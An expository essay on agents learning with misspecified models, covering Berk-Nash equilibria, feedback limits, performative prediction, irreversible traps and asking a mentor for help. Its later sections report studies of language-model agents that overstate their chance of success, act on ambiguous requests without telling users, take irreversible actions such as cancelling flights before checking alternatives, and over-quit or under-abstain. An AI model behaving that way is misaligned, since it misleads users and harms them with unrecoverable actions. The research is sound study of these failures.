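In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk worked out what a Bayesian learner comes to believe when all its hypotheses are false. Such a learner multiplies the odds of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to each new observation. If the observations come from a fixed source, its beliefs concentrate on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth,

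$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the true distribution and $q$ is the hypothesis.

For example, a cart may slip on 23 percent of its moves while its model allows only two slip rates, 10 and 50 percent. Their divergences from the true rate are 0.071 and 0.154, so the evidence favours 10 percent. After 100 moves with 23 slips, odds that started even are about 3,800 to 1 in favour of 10 percent. The model then assigns nearly all its probability to a rate less than half the real one, and further moves will bring that probability closer to 1.

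Berk's learner watches without acting, but a planner's actions also determine which data it gets. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this case. The agent takes the best action given its belief, and of the beliefs it considers possible, it holds the one that best fits the data this action produces. The cart that assumes one slip rate for the whole floor is at such a point when it estimates the rate at 23 percent and drives down the main aisle.

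### When learning makes a good plan worse

The cart started with a bad route and kept it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show that an agent can also start with the best action and learn its way to a worse one. Their agent is certain of its own ability, which it overrates, and has to learn about conditions outside its control. In a simplified version of their main example, average output is

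$$Q = a + \varphi - (x-\varphi)^2,$$

where $a$ is ability, $\varphi$ stands for the conditions, and $x$ is the action, which should match the conditions. Both $a$ and $\varphi$ are really 0, but the agent is certain that $a = 0.2$. It starts with the correct belief about conditions and the best action, $x = 0$.

The agent expects an output of 0.2 and gets 0. Because it never doubts its ability, it blames the conditions and looks for a value of $\varphi$ that explains the result. The equation $0.2 + \varphi - \varphi^2 = 0$ has a solution near the truth, at −0.171. If the agent had no choice of action, it would end up with a wrong belief but lose no output. But it lowers its action to match the supposed conditions. It then expects an output of 0.029 and gets −0.029, so it blames the conditions again.

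| Action | Average output | New estimate of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| −0.171 | −0.029 | −0.226 |
| −0.226 | −0.051 | −0.251 |
| −0.251 | −0.063 | −0.263 |
| … | … | … |
| −0.276 | −0.076 | −0.276 |

The drift stops at −0.276, where the expected output, $0.2 - 0.276$, equals the real one. By then, learning has raised the agent's loss from 0 to 0.076.

The table assumes that the agent keeps each action long enough for the newest results to outweigh the old ones. Heidhues and colleagues prove convergence without this assumption, for an agent that gets noisy results and revises its action every period. Their proof also requires a loss that rises less steeply than the squared loss. With the squared loss, a resting point exists only if the agent overrates its ability by 0.25 or less. If it overrates its ability by 0.3, its estimate of the conditions falls without limit.

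If the penalty for the same mismatch between action and conditions were 20 percent larger, the estimate would settle at −0.333 and the loss would rise from 0.076 to 0.133. An agent that underrates its ability by 0.2 ends with a much smaller loss of 0.029. From its good results, it first estimates conditions at 0.276, but acting on that estimate produces less output than it expected, so it lowers the estimate to 0.171.

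The theory of Heidhues and colleagues is about people, such as an overconfident manager who blames poor results on the team, takes over more of the work and so makes the results worse. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory test of the theory, in which letting biased participants experiment did not help them and in some cases made things worse. Engineers can build an equally fixed error into software by setting a number in its model wrongly. If they set the cart's motor power too high in the model, the fitted slip rate will also be too high to compensate, and the cart may start avoiding good aisles.

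The same mistake is harmless if output depends only on the sum of ability and conditions. The agent's pessimism about the conditions then exactly offsets its optimism about its ability, so it chooses the right action. Heidhues and colleagues show that this is essentially the only kind of task in which a wrong belief about ability never matters in the long run.

### Noticing the misfit and enlarging the model

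At the resting point, an agent's predictions are right on average, and the noise it infers from its results has exactly the distribution it expects. Heidhues and colleagues prove that checking its beliefs against its results would therefore not reveal the error, even with infinite data.

They pass because the agent has stopped varying its action. At the resting point, its model predicts an output of −0.153 for the original action, $x = 0$, but the real output is 0. A few trials of the original action would expose the error, but the model predicts a worse result for it than for the current action, so an agent that always follows its model won't try it. To find the error, the agent must sometimes take an action that its model predicts is worse.

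After noticing the misfit, the agent still has to repair its model. With ability fixed at 0.2, no single value for the conditions explains the results of both actions. If the engineers let ability vary as well, two actions are enough to determine both values. The first gives $a + \varphi - \varphi^2 = 0$ and the second gives $a + \varphi - (x-\varphi)^2 = -x^2$. Subtracting the equations leaves $2x\varphi = 0$, so $\varphi = 0$ and so $a = 0$. A separate slip rate for each aisle would repair the cart's model in the same way, after one trip down the side aisle.

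Enlarging the model is thus a good answer to both examples, but somebody has to guess which fixed assumption to replace with learned numbers, and learning each number takes data. A cart with a separate slip rate for each combination of 1,000 squares, 24 hours of the day and three kinds of weather has 72,000 numbers to learn. At 112 squares per trip, it needs at least 643 trips to observe each one once. If the big world hypothesis is right, no agent can replace every fixed assumption that might matter.

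### Small misfits that take exponentially many trials

A model whose predictions are all almost right can also be a poor guide to the best action. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, consider an agent that chooses among a large number of actions. Each action is described by $d$ numbers, called features, such as a route's length and number of turns. The agent's model predicts an action's reward as a weighted sum of its features. With the best possible weights, the prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The agent doesn't know those weights, but it learns the exact reward of one action from each trial.

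There is good news if the agent isn't too demanding. However many actions there are, about $4d\ln\ln d + 16$ well-chosen trials are enough to find one whose reward is within roughly

$$2\varepsilon\,(1+\sqrt{2d})$$

of the best. To guarantee a smaller shortfall $\delta$, the agent may need at least

$$\frac12\,\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\right)$$

trials on average, for some sets of features and enough actions. With 1,000 features and a misfit of half a point on a 100-point scale, fewer than 7,800 trials guarantee a result within 46 points of the best. Guaranteeing a result within one point can take 18 trillion.

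The proof hides a reward where the features give no clue to its location:

1. In $d$ dimensions, only $d$ arrows can be exactly perpendicular to one another. If the arrows may overlap slightly, the number that fit grows exponentially with $d$. With an overlap of up to 0.1, about 11,000 dimensions have room for a million arrows.
2. Give each of a million actions one of these arrows as its features. One action has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0.
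3. Use the rewarded action's own arrow as the weights. The weighted sum is 1 for that action and within 0.1 of zero for every other. The model therefore fits to within 0.1, wherever the reward is.
4. A trial of any other action returns 0, which rules out that action and no other. The agent needs about 500,000 trials on average.

The agent can't detect the misfit until it finds the reward, because every failed trial returns 0, which is exactly what a model with all its weights at zero predicts. A larger model with one feature per action would fit perfectly, but the agent would need about a million trials to learn its million weights. Ordinary accuracy tests would also miss the problem because they average over all actions.

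Learning without a model does not avoid the problem, as Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) show in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They place the reward at the end of one path through a tree of left and right turns. A tree with 30 levels has about 537 million end points. They prove exponential lower bounds on the number of trials needed by agents that learn a model, the values of actions, or only a policy. The bound for policies holds even if the features can express the best policy perfectly. All the bounds hold even if the agent knows where every turn leads, because it still doesn't know where the reward is.

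It is unclear how often a real agent would meet such a problem. Du and colleagues argue that their cases are not unusual, because almost any random choice of features makes the tree hard. This is true of the features, but the reward is unusual. Only one path earns anything, so a path that almost matches it earns no more than a random one. In a warehouse, a route that differs from the best one by a single turn usually earns almost as much. Lattimore and colleagues write that their own negative result has a "worst-case flavour".

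Expert demonstrations can also remove the difficulty. Du and colleagues note that if an expert demonstrates the best path and the agent imitates it, the number of demonstrations needed no longer grows exponentially. Their bound for model-learning agents also depends on how they measure the model's error. It applies when each individual transition probability is nearly right, but small errors can still add up across many possible next states. If the total error across those states is small, some methods need only a moderate number of trials.

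### Systems that no feedback rule can stabilise

In the previous examples, the agent's model or features were too crude. Control theorists have asked what feedback can achieve when the agent may use any model it likes, or none. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, answered this for systems of the form

$$y_{t+1} = f(y_t) + u_t + w_{t+1}.$$

Here $y_t$ is a single number (such as a machine's distance from its target), $u_t$ is the agent's correction, and $w_{t+1}$ is a disturbance of limited size. The agent sees $y_t$ but doesn't know the function $f$.

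The theorem concerns a whole class of possible functions. A function belongs to the class with constant $L$ if, for every $\ell$ greater than $L$, there is some finite $A$ such that

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \ell\,|x-x'| + A \quad\text{for all } x, x'.$$

The constant $L$ is a version of the Lipschitz constant, which also limits how fast errors grow in a rollout. The extra term $A$ allows jumps of limited size, so $L$ describes only how much the system amplifies large distances.

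A feedback rule computes the next correction from everything observed so far. *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, Guo's survey of this work, states the theorem as follows. If $L$ is less than $3/2 + \sqrt 2$, or about 2.91, some rule keeps the state bounded for every function in the class. If $L$ is at least that large, every rule lets the state grow without bound for some function in the class.

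Extra computing power can't change this, because the theorem covers every computable rule. The agent fails only because it has to learn $f$ while the system is running. An agent that already knew $f$ could set $u_t = -f(y_t)$ and cancel it at every step, however large $L$ is.

The constant follows from a race between learning and growth. Guo describes the rule that works below the threshold. The agent finds the earlier state nearest to the present one, assumes that $f$ has the same value here as it had there, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. Let $S_t$ be the width of that range. When the state has just left the old range, the nearest earlier state is $S_t - S_{t-1}$ away, so the agent's estimate of $f$ can be wrong by $L$ times that distance. (This ignores disturbances and small jumps.) In the worst case, the next state misses the middle by the same amount, and the new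 width is

$$S_{t+1} = \tfrac12 S_t + L\,(S_t - S_{t-1}).$$

The width can keep growing by a constant factor $z$ only if $z^2 - (L+\tfrac12)z + L = 0$ has a real solution. This requires $(L+\tfrac12)^2 \ge 4L$. When $L$ is above 1, that means $L \ge 3/2 + \sqrt2$.

Suppose the width has just doubled. With $L = 2$, it next grows by a factor of 1.5 and then of 1.17. The next calculated factor is below 1, so the state has landed back inside the range already explored. With $L = 3$, the width doubles again at every step, and the agent keeps learning, but only about places the system has already left. The calculation covers only this one rule, and the hard part of Xie and Guo's theorem is proving that no other rule does better.

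Knowing more about $f$ in advance would help the agent, but enlarging its model class would not, since it may already consider any function. Guo cites a related result for systems in which the agent knows $f$ except for one unknown multiplier and the disturbances are normally distributed. Feedback can then stabilise functions that grow as fast as $y^b$ for any $b$ below 4, far faster than any in Xie and Guo's class. Acting more often can also help. For a continuous system that can grow at a rate of up to $L$ per second, a stabilising rule exists if the time between corrections is less than $1.39/L$ seconds, and none exists if it is more than $7.53/L$ seconds. With $L = 2$, correcting every 0.6 seconds is enough, while correcting every four seconds is too slow. Guo leaves open whether a stabilising rule exists for intervals between the two limits.

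Real systems usually have more than one number in their state, which makes the guarantee weaker. Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, proves that a sharp threshold still exists in $d$ dimensions, but that it falls towards 1 as

$$1 + \frac{\ln d}{2d}.$$

The threshold is below 1.141 with 100 dimensions and below 1.02 with 1,000. A system with $L$ below 1 stays bounded without any control, so with 1,000 dimensions, learning from feedback extends the guarantee by less than 2 percent. Liu's counterexamples don't require any disturbances.

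These theorems concern guarantees for a whole class of functions. The function that defeats a rule is chosen for that rule, and the theorems don't establish what fraction of functions would defeat a sensible one. A given machine may well be an easy case. Real machines also have physical limits, so a runaway system hits a wall or blows a fuse, and its state never grows to infinity.

### Worlds that change faster than the agent can learn

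Xie and Guo's function $f$ stays the same, but if the world changes, old trials become less useful, which limits how many are worth using. Suppose the time that the cart needs for an aisle varies randomly by about 10 moves, and wear on the floor makes each trip take half a move longer than the last. The average of the last $n$ trips has a random error of $10/\sqrt n$ moves and lags by about $n/4$ moves. The combined error is smallest at about nine trips, when it is roughly four moves. An average of 100 trips would lag by about 25 moves. A model that includes a steady trend would remove the lag, but it wouldn't help if the floor got better and worse at random.

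Guo describes a case in which the agent knows everything about the system except its next change. At each step, the world multiplies the state by one of two factors, $A_1$ or $A_2$, and then adds the agent's correction and some noise. The factor switches with probability $p$ at each step, and the agent can't see which one is in force. A rule that keeps the average squared state bounded exists if and only if

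$$(A_2-A_1)^2\,p\,(1-p) < 1.$$

When the state is large, the agent can tell from the last result which factor was at work. It can then cancel the average of the factors it expects next. After this correction, each step multiplies the average squared state by the left-hand side, which therefore has to be below 1.

With factors of 1 and 4, the agent succeeds if the probability of a switch is below about 13 percent or above about 87 percent. Very frequent switching is easy to handle because the factors then alternate almost regularly. Between those limits, the agent fails because the changes are too unpredictable, and more trials can't help because it already knows both factors and the switching probability.

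### Worlds that respond to the prediction

A forecast can change what it forecasts, as in the earlier example of a market where publishing a forecast $p$ moves the price to $60 + 0.4p$. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study the usual response, which is to retrain the model on the latest data. Retraining works in this market because each round shrinks the distance to the correct forecast of 100 to 40 percent of what it was. A forecast of 80 produces a price of 92, and a forecast of 92 produces 96.8. If the price were $1.5p - 50$ instead, 100 would still be a correct forecast, but retraining from 101 would give forecasts of 101.5 and then 102.25, moving further from 100 each round.

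The general condition involves three numbers. The sensitivity $\eta$ is the furthest that the distribution of outcomes can move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The other two describe the loss, the penalty that training minimises. Strong convexity, $\gamma$, is the least curvature that the loss has in the parameters, and smoothness, $\beta$, is the fastest that its slope can change as the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

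$$\eta < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

with the distance to the final model shrinking by at least a constant factor each round. For a single forecast scored by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that the outcome must move less than the forecast does. If the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the response is weak.

Even when this condition fails, forecasters can sometimes succeed by keeping old data. Suppose a traffic app's forecast of a $p$-minute delay leads some drivers to avoid the road, so that the actual delay is $22 - 1.2p$ minutes. A forecast of 10 would be correct, but if the app starts at 11 and retrains on each new delay, its next forecasts are 8.8, 11.44 and 8.27, and the swings keep growing. If each new forecast is instead the average of the last two delays, the swings die out. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024),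 in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove in a general setting that using data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge on a broader class of problems. Averaging doesn't help in the runaway market, where every error pushes the price further in the same direction.

A forecaster who includes the response in the model needs even fewer rounds. In the first market, forecasts of 80 and 92 produce prices of 92 and 96.8. These two results are enough to determine the straight line relating price to forecast, which gives the correct forecast of 100. The same method works for the traffic app and the runaway market. It requires the response to be a straight line that doesn't change between rounds. Perdomo and colleagues similarly assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of outcomes, which may not hold in real markets.

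Convergence doesn't mean that the agent has found the best model either. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining on the data it produces would return the same model. In a case based on their coin-flip example, an event has a probability of $0.7 + 0.2\theta$ when the forecast is $0.5 + \theta$. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, and the event then happens 75 percent of the time. With a forecast of 83 percent, the event happens only 77 percent of the time, but the average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188. The higher forecast makes the event more likely, and so easier to predict. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether anyone wanted the event to become more likely. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to those with the lowest loss if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't react too sharply to the outcomes,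 and the outcomes don't react too sharply to the model, so the gap is often small.

An error that repeated trials do not remove can still matter to the people affected. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges an applicant high interest because its model predicts a default, which makes the default more likely. If 20 percent of such applicants default at the high interest rate and only 10 percent would default at a low one, a model that predicts 20 percent is correct year after year, and retraining leaves it unchanged. To discover the lower default rate, the bank would have to offer some of these applicants low interest, and it would lose money on them if 20 percent still defaulted.

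## Planning when a failed trial cannot be undone

The cart could back out of the puddle, and the bank could lower an interest rate it had set too high. Suppose instead that the aisle ends at two unmarked doors. One opens onto the customer's room, where the cart earns a point on every later move. The other opens onto a staircase, where the cart falls, breaks and never earns anything again. The foot of the stairs is a trap, a state from which the agent cannot reach a good outcome whatever it does next.

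### Two doors and one try

Suppose the cart has $T$ moves left and picks the left door with probability $q$. If the customer's room is on the left, the cart loses $(1-q)T$ points on average compared with a cart that always picks the correct door. If the room is on the right, it loses $qT$. The larger of these losses is at least $T/2$ for every $q$, so with 1,000 moves left, every rule loses at least 500 points on average in at least one of the two worlds. More computation doesn't help, because both worlds look the same until the cart has gone through a door. If the cart could drive back up, a wrong choice would waste only a few moves.

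In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and list the ways guarantees for trial and error avoid it. Some guarantees assume that somebody periodically resets the agent to its starting state. Others, including the theorem of Richens and colleagues, assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to compare the agent only with the best anyone could do from its current position. By that standard, a cart at the foot of the stairs is acting perfectly, since nobody could earn any reward from there. People who say that a powerful AI must be right the first time are in effect claiming that its first serious failure would be a trap.

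### Why trying everything ends badly

Even that lenient standard is dangerous, according to Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every world that a computer program could simulate, its expected reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it has ended up. They also assume that the real world contains no heaven, meaning that the agent can't secure nearly the highest possible reward for ever. Their argument runs as follows:

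1. Suppose that the agent keeps getting the chance to take some course of action but takes it only nine times.
2. A program could simulate another world that has matched the real one so far, but in which the tenth try brings the highest reward for ever.
3. An agent that never makes the tenth try would do permanently worse than it could in that other world, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every course of action, including any that has a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying it. Its chance of surviving $N$ such tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$.

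With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the agent has at most a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving 10,000 tries. It can escape this risk only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world with no way to harm itself could do very little.

The theorem doesn't give a time for the disaster, and it applies only to agents that treat every computable world as possible. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep jumping to find out.

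The alternative is to stop exploring when the likely gain no longer outweighs the likely loss, as an agent does in an example by Cohen and colleagues. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If the action still gives nothing at step 100, the agent raises the probability that it never will to 102 in 103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again. If the action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent receives half the reward it could have received from then on.

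### Learning from a mentor

A cart can avoid opening the doors itself if it can ask someone who works in the building. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more by watching. Mentee has a finite amount to learn, so it hands over control less and less often, and its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

In one experiment, Mentee moved around a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee doesn't cover safety, though, because Mentee can still enter a trap when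 it acts alone on a wrong prediction.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do.

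The agent also needs advice about one situation to carry over to similar ones. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's choice there. The assumption, called local generalization, is that

$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

The mentor's choice in $x'$ is therefore nearly as safe in $x$ if the two situations are close together.

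This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of rounds, it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into narrow sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent never asks about at least nine in ten sections, and there it guesses wrongly half the time. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, but about 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the agent's chance of survival to roughly 0.001 percent.

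The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent runs such an algorithm, but before taking a proposed action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen that action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the planned number of rounds grows, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both approach zero.

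The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn rewards. It compares the agent's rewards with those of a mentor who starts in the same place but makes their own choices, so a cart on the stairs does not score well merely because it can earn nothing more from there. The drawback is that the agent asks many questions. Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps on which it asks one falls only as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Over a million steps, this is about 3 percent for one dimension and 53 percent for ten. Reaching 1 percent with ten dimensions would take $10^{44}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

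A mentor has to choose a safe action in the situation at hand, but doesn't need to know which action is best, why the chosen one is safe or how likely disaster is. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor may avoid some dangerous actions only because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising the danger. An agent can safely copy such a mentor but shouldn't rely on them to veto dangerous plans it comes up with itself.

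The guarantee depends on how good the mentor is, so a cart whose mentor would take the stairs may take them too. The agent also has to observe everything relevant about its situation and correctly judge how similar that situation is to earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues liken this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that a plan gains 100 points with probability 0.7 and loses 200 otherwise. It is worth

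$$0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 200 = 10$$

points on average. A perfect test that costs 5 points allows the agent to drop the plan whenever it would fail, which raises the value to $70 - 5 = 65$.

If the test misses half of the failures, the agent still suffers the loss 15 percent of the time, and the value is

$$70 - 0.15 \times 200 - 5 = 35.$$

If the misses are independent, running this test twice raises the value to 45, after subtracting 10 points for the two runs. If both runs miss the same failures, the value drops to 30. False alarms also lower the value, to 21 for a single test that misses half the failures and rejects one good plan in five.

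If failure instead leads to a trap and loses the agent 2,000 points, the untested plan is worth −530, so the agent should do nothing and earn zero. With a perfect test, the opportunity is still worth 65 points. But with the test that misses half the failures, an agent that trusted every pass would lose 235 points on average. It should reject the plan whatever the result, so running the test would only lose it 5 points. The test is worth running only if it misses fewer than about 11 percent of failures.

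The agent must also be able to survive the test. It can safely check for a floor by pushing a broom handle through the door, but if it drives through and there is no floor, it will fall.

### Other precautions and their prices

**Pessimistic planning** penalises plans where the world model is uncertain. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train several models and see how much their predictions disagree. Zidan and colleagues explain that strong disagreement suggests the models are extrapolating beyond their training data. The planner multiplies the disagreement by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from the plan's average score.

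Suppose three models predict 100, 100 and 40 points for a shortcut, and all three predict 75 for the usual route. The shortcut's predictions have an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 28. With $\lambda = 0$ the cart takes the shortcut, but with $\lambda = 1$ the shortcut scores only $80 - 28 = 52$ and the cart takes the usual route. If the shortcut is really worth 100 points, the cart loses 25 points per delivery by avoiding it, and the models' predictions for it stay far apart because the cart never collects data there. Plan2Explore, an exploration method, instead rewards the agent for going where its models' predictions differ.

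*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows this trade-off for a simulated four-legged robot. A heavier penalty kept the robot in more familiar states and narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated rewards, but also lowered the imagined reward.

Planning with uncertainty can also help without any penalty. In *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a robot navigated a simulated kitchen in which the goal was often hidden at the start. With the same search budget, a model that represented several possible outcomes succeeded in 71.7 percent of 60 episodes, compared with 45.0 percent for a version of LeWorldModel that predicts a single outcome. The difference is probably not due to chance, but a failure in this kitchen only ended an episode, so the experiment provides little evidence about avoiding traps.

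**Testing on a small scale** limits the loss. A company with a hundred carts can send one through the left door and share the result with the other 99. If the staircase traps that cart, the company still has the rest of the fleet. But a small trial causes a delay, and it can miss faults that are rare or that appear only at full scale, such as a jam when all hundred carts use the same door.

**Taking reversible steps first** keeps the agent's options open while it learns more. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. Once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, a better planner can't reduce the loss. Engineers can limit the loss in advance by giving the agent tools with an undo function or by postponing irreversible steps. For example, an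 agent changing a flight should find a new seat before it cancels the old one. This approach takes time, and the reversible option often costs more, as a refundable ticket does.

An action may also be less reversible than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) warns that restoring a local file doesn't undo its disclosure to someone else. Agents can become less careful when they know an action is reversible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 language-model agents on requests that could match more than one item. In one version of the test, four of them went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about the ambiguity at most half the time, and users are unlikely to reverse a mistake they haven't been told about.

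**Keeping reserves** makes some otherwise fatal failures recoverable. A cart that turns round after using half its battery can get home if the way back takes no more energy than the way out, but it can travel only half as far from home. The rule also relies on the cart's world model to predict the energy needed for the return, because a cart that rolled down a long ramp on the way out will need more than half its battery to climb back.

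### When the agent misjudges its own uncertainty

An agent that underestimates the danger may take no precautions. Suppose the agent in the testing example believes its plan fails 2 percent of the time, when the true figure is 30 percent. It expects 94 points without the perfect test and 93 with it, so it skips the test. It then earns 10 points on average, when it would have earned 65 with the test.

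Pessimistic planning has the same weakness. If all three models were trained on a floor plan that shows a level corridor behind the wrong door, they will all predict that corridor. Their disagreement is then zero, and so is the penalty, however large $\lambda$ is. The cart also won't query its mentor if it classifies this corridor as similar to familiar ones.

Current language-model agents often overestimate their chance of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22 percent of tasks predicted 77 percent. If a plan gains 100 points when it succeeds and loses 200 when it fails, its expected value is 31 points at a 77 percent chance of success but −134 at 22 percent. The agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than their reviews of the finished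 work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Prompting the agents to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was consistently too high with all three methods it tested. The estimates were still useful for ranking cases. If a supervisor has time for ten questions a day, the agent can ask about the ten cases where it is least confident. But to find out whether ten questions are enough, somebody has to compare past estimates with actual results. Such a record is easy to collect for failures that the agent survives, but for traps, engineers have to assume that the agent is about as overconfident as it is elsewhere.

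### Agents that stop or ask

Many language-model agents stop more often if they are told when to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as granting someone access to a house. A prompt that only mentioned that the agent could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A prompt that required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

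Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but the change differed between models. Among the six commercial models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10, while helpfulness rose slightly among the six open models, most of which rarely quit. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 percent of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 quit only 12 percent, and its safety score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. A language model simulated the tools, and another scored the results. The tasks were designed to be risky and unclear, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent abandon a harmless request.

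In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents for both kinds of mistake, acting when they should hold back and holding back when they should act. They built 263 pairs of tasks. One version in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5 percent, and 13 models scored below 50 percent. Skill at ordinary tasks did not reliably predict the ability to hold back. Each model attempted each task only once, and newer models may do better.

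Some agents recognised the problem only after taking an irreversible action, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, these agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the difficulty. This leaves the traveller without a flight, even if the agent's final message is accurate.

When nobody has tried a plan, there may be no mentor who knows what is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might then learn from bad but survivable experiences, as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Their theory doesn't yet cover such learning. Cohen and colleagues compare it to childhood, when parents try to provide surroundings where a child might break an arm but not a neck. For the cart, this could be a practice warehouse with one low step behind a door. Falling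 off the step could teach the cart what a drop does to it, but the lesson would help only if the cart later recognised a staircase as a larger version of the same danger.

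## Could a far more capable agent do without experiments?

A cart that falls off a low practice step may learn something about staircases. A much more intelligent cart might not need to fall, because it could calculate what would happen from the height of the stairs, its own weight and the strength of its axles. Some people expect that an agent far more intelligent than any human could carry out unfamiliar plans correctly on the first try, using only what people have already recorded. Others expect that it would still need experiments, though perhaps fewer.

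### What practice adds when the structure is known

In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that practical experience is never the only way for people or machines to become good at something. He describes a skill as a set of rules of thumb about which actions tend to achieve a given goal in a given environment. In his account, an agent that knows the goal and the environment's structure can derive these rules, so practice gives it no further information.

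Information theory expresses the argument exactly. Let the entropy $H(E)$ be the agent's uncertainty about the environment $E$, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The information about $E$ that the agent can expect from a trial with result $Y$ is

$$I(E;Y) = H(E) - H(E \mid Y),$$

the uncertainty before the trial minus the average uncertainty after it. If the agent already knows $E$, both terms are zero, and so is the information. If eight structures are equally likely, the agent lacks three bits. A trial with a yes-or-no result supplies at most one of them, so the agent needs at least three trials to be sure of identifying the structure.

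Ruthenis gives the example of someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe and hears the rules again. Without playing random games, they will see at once that the centre is a good first square because it keeps the most options open. Similarly, a mathematician who learns a new theorem in a familiar field doesn't try it on random strings of symbols.

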